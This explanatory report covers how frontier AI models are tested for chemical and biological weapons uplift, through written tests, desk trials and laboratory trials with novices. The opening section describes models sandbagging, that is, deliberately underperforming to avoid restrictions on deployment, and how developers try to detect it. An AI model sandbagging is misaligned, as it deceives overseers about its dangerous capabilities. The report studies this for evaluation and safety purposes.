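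There is some evidence that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Opus 4, and Apollo reported that the snapshot could underperform when it found information that a high score would stop its deployment. In most of the scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, so the results show what it could do under pressure but don't establish whether it underperformed on biology tests.

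The most direct check for strategic underperformance is to read the model's written reasoning. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 on samples from its AI research, cyber and CBRN tests. For several tasks, it also generated the reasoning again after telling the model that nobody at the company would see it. It found no sign of strategic underperformance. But in about 2% of the extended-thinking transcripts from one biology test, the helpful-only model's reasoning included a plan to give less detail on the grounds that the request was harmful. This looks like an effect of leftover safety training rather than a strategy, but it would still lower the score.

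For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpfulness, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. In the Opus 4.5 sample, every flagged problem was a grading error except the refusals on one biology test. In the Opus 4.6 sample, Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

These checks work best if a sandbagging model writes down what it is doing. Anthropic thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing that they are doing so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubted that developers could count on this continuing, and expected it to fail when the danger was greatest. Anthropic accepts part of this point, writing that sufficiently subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by its assessment. Sample size also limits the checks, since 1,000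 transcripts spread evenly over 200 tasks would be only five per task.

Anthropic's second check does not depend on the written reasoning. If a model starts to sandbag partway through training, its scores on some tasks should fall while its general ability rises. The company therefore looked for tasks on which an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6 had clearly beaten a later one. It found eight among about 200:

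| Tasks with falling scores | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Close to saturation and prone to exploits; scores were still high |
| Three on CBRN | Later safety-trained snapshots refused; the helpful-only one scored highly |
| One on cyber | A quirk that appeared only in shorter contexts |
| Two on CBRN, with few refusals | Not clear; probably harmless variation |

Anthropic had no clear explanation for a drop in scores between snapshots on two CBRN tests, but it made only a cursory investigation and was not worried by the drop. Comparing scores across snapshots would also miss a model that had underperformed from the first snapshot onwards, since its scores would show no drop.

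A third approach is to examine and alter the model's internal activity. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared this activity on prompts that indicated a test with activity on prompts that did not. It then weakened the pattern that distinguished the two while the model answered two sets of LAB-Bench questions. If the model had been holding back because it recognised a test, its scores should have risen. The scores did not change significantly, either in this experiment or when Anthropic weakened the patterns linked to refusal. Anthropic also found no evidence of sandbagging on LAB-Bench with Opus 4.6.

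This result is encouraging but narrow. LAB-Bench covers ordinary biology research, where a model has little incentive to underperform, and Anthropic distinguished it from the dangerous-capability tests that its policy requires. In tests of Opus 4.6's general conduct, weakening one of these patterns moderately increased misbehaviour, so evaluation awareness may matter more for how a model behaves than for how well it answers biology questions. Evaluation awareness also does not seem to be going away. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, although one measure suggested the opposite.

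Training may reveal hidden ability more reliably than prompting. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones these were. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

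These false alarms are a serious problem for someone trying to catch a sandbagging model, but they matter much less to a developer that wants to know how capable the model can be, because the higher score is the useful one whatever caused the rise. The main doubt is whether the method would work as well on a model that had learned to sandbag by itself. The paper recommends such training as a short-term measure and calls for more research on whether it will stay effective.

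### How much is enough

All of this has to fit into the time before release. As a result, Anthropic reuses earlier snapshots for its slowest tests, which can make a model look weaker than it is. For example, the snapshot of Sonnet 4 used in a trial with people was probably less capable than the final model. People in trials may also get less from a model than it can produce alone, which would add to the underestimate.

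Time pressure also affects the testing software. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix and analyse the model's own evaluations under time pressure. It did not think this created a significant risk in this case, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they do not fully understand. An ordinary bug in that code could lower a score even if the model was not sandbagging.

Developers have a deadline for testing a model before release, but users can keep trying new prompts and scaffolds for as long as the model is available. The ability that developers measure is therefore a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

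No test can prove that a model has shown its full ability, but some evidence would make that claim more credible. Developers could try their methods on models with a known, hidden ability, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* did, and report how much of it they recovered. They could also show that further effort had stopped raising the model's score. In the cyber half of OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues tried several methods besides their main training run, and none added more than four percentage points. An outside team's failure to beat the developer's score would be even stronger evidence, since that team would not share the developer's blind spots.

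The reasons for failure also affect how to interpret a low score. If most failed attempts end in refusals, broken tools or a time limit, the testers have more work to do to bring out the model's full ability. If the model has the right tools and enough time and still gets the biology wrong, the low score is more likely to reflect its ability.

A developer could then compare the model's distance from the threshold with the gains that elicitation has already produced. If the best methods added eight points and the model is still thirty points short, only a surprisingly large improvement would change the result. If the model is three points short, an ordinary improvement in prompts or tools after release could be enough to reach the threshold.

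## Planning and question trials with people

To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who do not. In a desk trial, volunteers only write plans or answer questions, so it is cheaper and safer than a laboratory trial.

Desk trials are designed like clinical trials in medicine. Researchers assign volunteers to groups at random, so that differences in skill and motivation tend to even out. One group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Experts grade the work without knowing who had the model, because a grader who expects the model to help might mark its users more generously. The difference between the groups' average scores is an estimate of uplift for that task and that kind of person.

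Chance can also produce a difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time. A small trial can meet this standard only if the effect is large. As a rough guide, a trial with n₁ people in one group and n₂ in the other has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

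where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. With 25 people in each group this comes to 0.8 standard deviations, a gain that would lift an average person above about 79% of the control group. Researchers would often miss a smaller gain and report no significant difference, just as they would if the model had not helped at all.

### Two early trials

The first trials, both from 2024, had this problem. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the research institute RAND had 15 teams of three plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and the teams with models did not do significantly better. With so few teams, the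 trial was likely to detect a gain only if it was at least about 1.6 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above roughly 95% of those without a model. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the second trial, which involved 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4. It raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. The two gains are also hard to compare, because only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests.

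Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat either result as conclusive, and that both were more useful for designing better research. Newer models have long since surpassed those in both trials, so even a firm finding of no uplift would be weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Two years later, researchers at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), they gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets. Six were question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, its successors on pathogens and molecular biology, and LAB-Bench, and the other two were long computer tasks. The group with AI access could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini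 2.5 Pro. The control group could search the web but had to avoid AI-written summaries.

Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate. Even the bottom of the interval would take a novice from 5% to about 12%. Models available in 2025 almost certainly helped these people with these questions.

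| Task set | Novices with models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without models, 5.1%; experts, 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without models, 10.4%; experts, 31.0%; models alone, 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts, 32.5%; models alone, 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Models alone, 60.5% |
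| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 27.8% | Models alone, 10.7% on average and 21.1% at best |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 77.8% | Novices without models, 16.7% |
| Long virology task | 53.4% | Novices without models, 58.2% |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. However, the experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on the same kind of question. Novices with models and more time can therefore outscore experts, but this doesn't show that they have become as capable as experts.

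The number of people is a bigger limitation than the number of questions. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered all six question sets, just over 200 problems in total. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. This is an efficient way to measure how much models helped those ten, but another ten might have gained much more or much less. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. The other 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one computer task each, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to a group.

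The small number of participants also affects individual rows of the table. The scores on the coding task are consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with models and one of six succeeding without. The difference is large, but different results from two or three people could have changed it considerably.

Models gave no measurable help on the long virology task, which could take up to 13 hours. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so the control group didn't have to find it. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right source, and someone who already has that source would gain less from a model. But only 15 people did this task, and some models refused to help with it, so the lack of uplift may have other causes.

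### When the person lowers the score

The best model working alone usually outscored novices who had models to help them. On the molecular biology set, models alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices who could consult them, so a novice would have done far better by copying a good model's answers.

About 83% of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is normally sensible, but a novice who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may reject the right one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

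A desk trial measures the users' skill with models as well as the models' ability. If people learn when to trust a model, uplift could grow even without a better model. A trial with inexperienced users may understate what a practised user would gain.

Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, since novices with models scored 27.8% on it and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But this set had only 18 problems, each answered by one person, so the sampling error is about twenty points either way. Five right answers would give 27.8%. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting answers for this set early because a few participants had found some of the questions posted online.

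The models made people more confident as well as more accurate, and the confidence was often misplaced. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test could spoil everything that follows in a long project, and a person who feels sure has little reason to look for it.

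Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of the participants given models mentioned no difficulty with the models' safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for uplift. The Virology Capabilities Test contains no overtly hazardous material, so models had less reason to refuse its questions than they would have to refuse an open request for help with a weapon. The percentage also depends on what participants chose to write, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

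### Amazon's trial in four domains

These questions had right answers, whereas an attacker would need to make a plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of planning at Amazon, with 527 participants and a model the company had not yet released. The researchers ran the trial separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 35 to 49 people in each group.

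The participants resembled the novices described in most developers' lower thresholds. For three of the domains, they needed to have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear part had no minimum coursework requirement, because Gupta and colleagues thought ordinary coursework would make little difference to its scenario, which was about smuggling material. Each participant received a scenario and a profile of an imaginary attacker, and wrote a plan for each stage.

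Gupta and colleagues separated two ways in which a model could help. One is to help someone write a plan from nothing, and the other is to help someone improve a plan they already have. They used three groups:

- Group A wrote a plan without the model on the first day, and revised it with the model on the second.
- Group B wrote a plan without the model and then left.
- Group C wrote a plan with the model and then left.

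The researchers measured help with writing plans by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. They measured help with improving them by comparing Group A's second-day plans with its own first-day plans.

The comparison of improved plans doesn't separate the model's effect from the effect of extra time. The first session lasted six hours and the second lasted four, so Group A had both a model and four more hours. Nobody revised a plan without the model. If people would have improved their plans anyway, the measured gain overstates the model's effect. Asking Group B to return for a second day without the model would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra time.

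The grading was more thorough than in the earlier trials. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or organised crime scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. If two scores differed too much, another expert also scored the plan. The graders rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and chance of success, then estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

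Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, by Amazon's rule, only in the radiological domain. The experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. In the chemical domain, then, the instruction was usually at expert level but produced no material uplift. Good instruction may add little when people can find enough on the internet in six hours, or when they cannot use what they are taught. The rule may also have missed a real gain.

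### How much the rule could miss

Amazon would declare material uplift only if at least one of the graders' measures showed a statistically significant gain in both writing and improving. The gain also had to be at least 10% of the measure's scale, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. The researchers applied a standard Bonferroni correction, which makes the test for significance stricter to account for the number of measures.

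One good reason for a strict rule is that graders scored several measures at each stage of the plan, in four domains, so a looser rule would probably have produced false alarms. Requiring a minimum gain also stops a tiny difference from counting just because the trial was large.

But this strictness makes real uplift easier to miss, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model helps with one stage of a plan, and each comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. With twenty measures, the correction lowers the level to 0.25%, and each comparison's chance of detecting the effect falls to about 41%. If the two comparisons are independent, the chance that both detect it is about 17%, so the researchers would report no material uplift about five times out of six.

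A gain that affected many measures would be easier to catch, since any one of them can pass. The rule is therefore weakest when a model removes a single obstacle and does little else. This matters because a single obstacle may be what stops an attacker.

The chemical result shows how a gain can fall short of the rule. The model significantly helped people revise the operational side of their plans but did not produce matching gains in plans written from scratch. Gupta and colleagues described this result as approaching the threshold for material uplift. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra four hours. In at least one domain, the writing and revising comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions, so a rule that requires a gain in both can discard a strong result in one.

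The ten-point minimum causes a different problem for rare outcomes. Technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Neither figure could be ten points higher than the control group's, even if every control plan had scored zero. If the model had raised the chance of mass casualties from 0.5% to 2.6%, the increase would have been about fivefold but would not have counted as material uplift on that measure.

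Amazon's rule thus works like a rule-in test, and failing to meet it is not good evidence that uplift is absent. To rule out uplift, researchers would first have to set the largest gain they could tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below it. Amazon's trial was large enough to support a useful statement about the size of the gain. With about 45 people using the model and 90 in the control group, a 95% interval extends roughly a third of a standard deviation either side of the measured gain. A measured gain near zero in biology would therefore be strong evidence against a large average effect, and reporting this would be more informative than a verdict of "no material uplift" alone.

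After the trial, Amazon trained the model further on the kinds of help that had produced the radiological uplift, and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues write that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. This was a sensible use of the result, and it shows that a desk trial can lead to changes in a model before release. But the second test used the same framework, so the doubt about negative results applies to it too. If a model had only narrowly exceeded a threshold, a small reduction in uplift could bring it below.

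### A trial without an internet-only group

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower trial, which compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten with each model, had five hours to write a plan for a biological weapon. They did not know which model they had and could use nothing else.

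An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Without this person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection took the averages as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, while acknowledging that the difference was not significant. It also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no comparison group working without a model. The zeros suggest that most people like these could not write a sound plan in five hours with either model, but the trial did not test how they would have done with the internet alone. The person who scored 56 might have done badly without Kimi K3.

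That person deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets when researchers estimate an average, because a weapon able to cause mass casualties needs only one successful maker. Safeguards are meant to stop the rare high scorer. A group of ten is too small to look for such people. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a strong plan, a group of ten would include no such novice 35% of the time. If it enabled one in a hundred, the group would include none 90% of the time.

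The trial's result is also very different from Beam's scores when it worked alone. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, above the expert reference of 31% and the highest of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection compared. But nine of the ten novices who used Beam did not produce a plan that earned any points. As in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, users did not gain the model's full ability.

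Refusals may explain part of the difference between Beam and Kimi K3. On a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Reflection describes the version in the trial only as a pre-launch checkpoint. If that version still had its refusals, the trial measured how well they held up against novices for five hours. An attacker could remove the refusals by retraining the model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

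### From volunteers to attackers

Even in a well-designed trial, volunteers are imperfect stand-ins for attackers. Most people who answered questions for Zhang and colleagues were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for doing well. OpenAI limited its sessions to five hours, and Gupta and colleagues gave people six hours for the first plan. Real attackers might have weeks or months. The extra time might increase or reduce the uplift, because a determined attacker could keep asking until a model became useful, or could find better information without it.

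Attackers may also be worse at planning than students who sign up for a study. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Participants were willing to spend a day or two on a demanding exercise, so they may be unusually diligent. Their average result cannot show how a model would affect an unstable person working alone, or an organised group that can share the work and catch its own mistakes.

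Blinding the graders is hard because the length and style of an answer can reveal that a model was used. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more lists. OpenAI also saw longer answers in its trial, and suggested that people who search the internet may leave out details they have found. Amazon's staff removed remarks that showed a model had been used, but an experienced grader might still recognise its style. Length can also raise a score for completeness without improving the plan.

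The larger difficulty is that graders have to guess whether a plan would succeed. In Amazon's trial, technical experts gave the biological plans made with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while experts on terrorism and organised crime gave the same plans 19.6%. Some disagreement is natural because the two groups know about different parts of an attack, but the second estimate is more than seven times the first, and choosing between them can change a trial's conclusion.

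Amazon made such a choice when it judged whether plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. It compared the lower of the two groups' averages with the record of past plots. For biological weapons, 23 of 89 recorded plots had led to the use of an agent, so Amazon set the cut-off for delivery at 26%. The technical experts' average was 7%, but the other group's was 25%, just below the cut-off. For mass casualties, the second group's estimate would have put the plans well above the 4% cut-off.

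The cut-offs were 55% for chemical plans, 26% for biological plans and 7% for radiological plans, because past plots had succeeded at different rates. The experts on terrorism and organised crime gave all three kinds of plan nearly the same chance of delivery, between 23% and 25%. A radiological plan could therefore count as reliable with a rating far too low for a chemical plan.

More graders would make these averages steadier but not more accurate, because no one can compare them with what would have happened if the plans had been carried out. Gupta and colleagues call the artificiality of their method irreducible, since nobody may carry out the plans. A convincing plan may contain an error that would appear on the first day of practical work, while one with an obvious error may be more dangerous than its score suggests if its author would notice the failure, ask the model what went wrong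 and try again.

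## Trials in a real laboratory

A laboratory trial tests a plan by carrying it out, so nobody has to guess whether it would succeed. By early 2025 models had overtaken experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn the models' advice into a working experiment, so researchers wanted laboratory trials. Someone doing an experiment has to measure tiny volumes accurately, keep samples clean and notice when something looks wrong.

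### A pilot with ten people

The first public studies were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person worked separately and could try twice.

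| Result | Internet and o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

All three rows favour the model, but chance could easily explain them. If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. With groups of five, even five successes against two would not have been statistically significant.

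Specialists also gave brief help to people who were stuck, so that everyone could complete as much of the task as possible. This probably helped both groups and makes the later results harder to interpret. Most of the control group eventually finished, which left little room to measure a benefit from o1.

The pilot was more useful for showing how people and models work together. In an early version, volunteers used a ChatGPT model with voice and video, which often told them to press a nonexistent red button on the equipment. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but people said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future studies should focus more on how models help or hinder people and less on statistical significance. That is reasonable for research, but a developer deciding whether a model crosses a threshold also needs to know how large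 the effect is.

### Eight weeks with 153 novices

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with METR, which evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

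The researchers assigned 76 people at random to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

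The participants attempted five tasks in basic molecular biology. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the work of making a virus but used materials that do not cause disease. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but could not ask another person for help or study at home. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

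Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered success on all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with models and five people without them succeeded on all three.

| Task | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Core task A | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
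| Core task C | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Additional task | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if the models made no difference. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

There were other signs of a benefit. On core task A, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models passed this task, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tasks they tested. With five independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time.

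People with models also got further within the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every earlier step, so the comparisons largely repeat one another.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which is sensible when each task has few successes. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that they help at all. However, the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it partly assumes that AI models have similar effects on different tasks. The estimated benefit is much smaller than the more than threefold gain in accuracy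 that Zhang and colleagues found when novices answered questions at a desk.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many participants would complete the core sequence.

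| Median forecast | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virology experts | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they greatly overestimated how well novices in both groups would do. Their two median forecasts imply that models would raise success by about a third, which is almost exactly what Hong and colleagues estimated for the core sequence with their Bayesian model. The virologists may therefore have misjudged the difficulty of the tasks much more than the relative benefit of the models.

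Learning the result only slightly changed the forecasters' wider views. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even a clear result about novices would have applied to only part of the risk.

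### The floor effect

So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could detect only a very large improvement, a problem known as a floor effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. They expected 58.5% of the internet group to pass core task B and 42% to pass core task C, but only 18% and 12% did. A person had to pass all three core tasks to count as a success, so the low pass rates on B and C were enough to make successes rare.

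The formula used above for desk trials also works for a pass-or-fail result. If a fraction p of a group succeeds, the variance of the individual results is p(1 − p). With n people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ when

p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For this trial, p₁ is 6.6% and n is about 76. The value of p₂ that fits is about 22%, as the following steps show:

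- The variance without models is 0.066 × 0.934, or 0.062.
- The variance with models is 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.172.
- Their sum divided by 76 is about 0.0031, and the square root of this is 0.055.
- Multiplying by 2.8 gives about 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points.

A rise from 6.6% to 22% is 15.4 points, so the two sides agree. Models would have had to more than triple the success rate, to about 17 people out of 77, for the trial to detect the improvement reliably. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and is easier to pass, but the required rate is still about 20% or 21%.

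Their own calculation was slightly more favourable but led to the same conclusion. They found that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, which would mean a success rate of about 17.5%. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would nearly double the success rate, to about 12%.

The trial was still large enough to rule out what most forecasters expected. If 27% of people with models could complete the core sequence, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, the chance would be about 0.4%. This is strong evidence against a high success rate. The evidence against a moderate relative gain is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and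 a doubling.

A repeat of the trial could reduce this problem by recruiting more people, or by giving them easier tasks or more time. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as before. If easier tasks or more time raised the control group's success rate to 30%, 76 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to about 52%, or 1.7 times that rate. But easier tasks would be less like the difficult work they stand in for, and tasks as easy as the one at Los Alamos leave models little room to help.

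### Was practical skill the barrier?

Experts already disagreed about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the trial seems at first to support those who think it matters a great deal. The models scored well on written laboratory questions, but people who had them for eight weeks did not complete the core sequence more often than people without them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. People with models also thought less of them in the eighth week than in the second.

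However, a lack of practical skill was evidently not an absolute barrier in core task A. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group passed it without one.

A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models, described by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier, since someone who follows wrong advice will fail however skilled they are. The trial can't show how many participants would have succeeded with correct advice, so it can't measure the barrier of practical skill by itself.

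A third possibility is that the models could have helped participants more than they did. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. METR (2026), a researcher's account of lessons from the trial, suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. Participants who used models more were not significantly more likely to pass core task A, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because some may have used them more because their experiments kept failing.

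### Was the trial too small and too early?

The calculations above suggest that a larger trial with the same models would be unlikely to show that most novices can complete the core sequence, but it might well show that more novices complete it with the models than without them.

The objection that the trial came too early has become more important since. Participants used mid-2025 models, and GPT-5 became available to them only in the second half of the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice than those did. People using newer models should do better if wrong advice was one of the main obstacles, but better advice would make less difference if the main obstacle was practical skill.

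Only a new trial with people can distinguish these possibilities, and no results from one using 2026 models appear to have been reported by early November 2026. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its method. After seeing the first result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat. A repeat of the same size could not reliably distinguish that rate from no improvement.

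Newer models are still mostly tested on their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data.

### Better procedures in expert hands

Some laboratory studies have used newer models than most of the Active Site trial did, but for a different purpose. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard molecular biology procedure. The work was done with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on a harmless test system. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The final procedure produced 79 times as much correct product as the original from the same amount of starting material, which the scientists confirmed in three independent experiments.

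This is good evidence that a model's advice can work in the laboratory, and that a model can use experimental results to improve it. It is little evidence about novices, because trained scientists supplied the practical skill that participants in the Active Site trial lacked. The scientists also started from a procedure that already worked, whereas a novice would first have to get one working.

The study does not measure uplift for experts either. No comparison group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without GPT-5, so nobody knows how much scientists would have achieved unaided. OpenAI also notes that the gains are specific to its experimental set-up.

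Robots could eventually take over some of the manual work. In the same study, a robot carried out an early version of the improved procedure and achieved nearly the same relative gain as people did, but only about a tenth of their absolute output. OpenAI attributes this difference partly to the robot's less precise handling.

A later project shows how hard it can be to separate a model's contribution from other changes. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to design more than 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory. They cut the cost of making a common test protein to 40% below an earlier record. The largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools, but the scientists improved their biological materials at the same time. There was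 no comparison group, so the 40% cut cannot be credited to the model alone.

### Why trials arrive late

A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the Active Site trial. The trial finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 before the results appeared. According to METR, developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so a trial like this cannot fit into the schedule for every model.

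The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for creating LAB-Bench. A developer can reuse a written test cheaply, but only until models saturate it. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money, especially people who can organise a large trial. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model would cost little, although comparing that model separately would require more participants.

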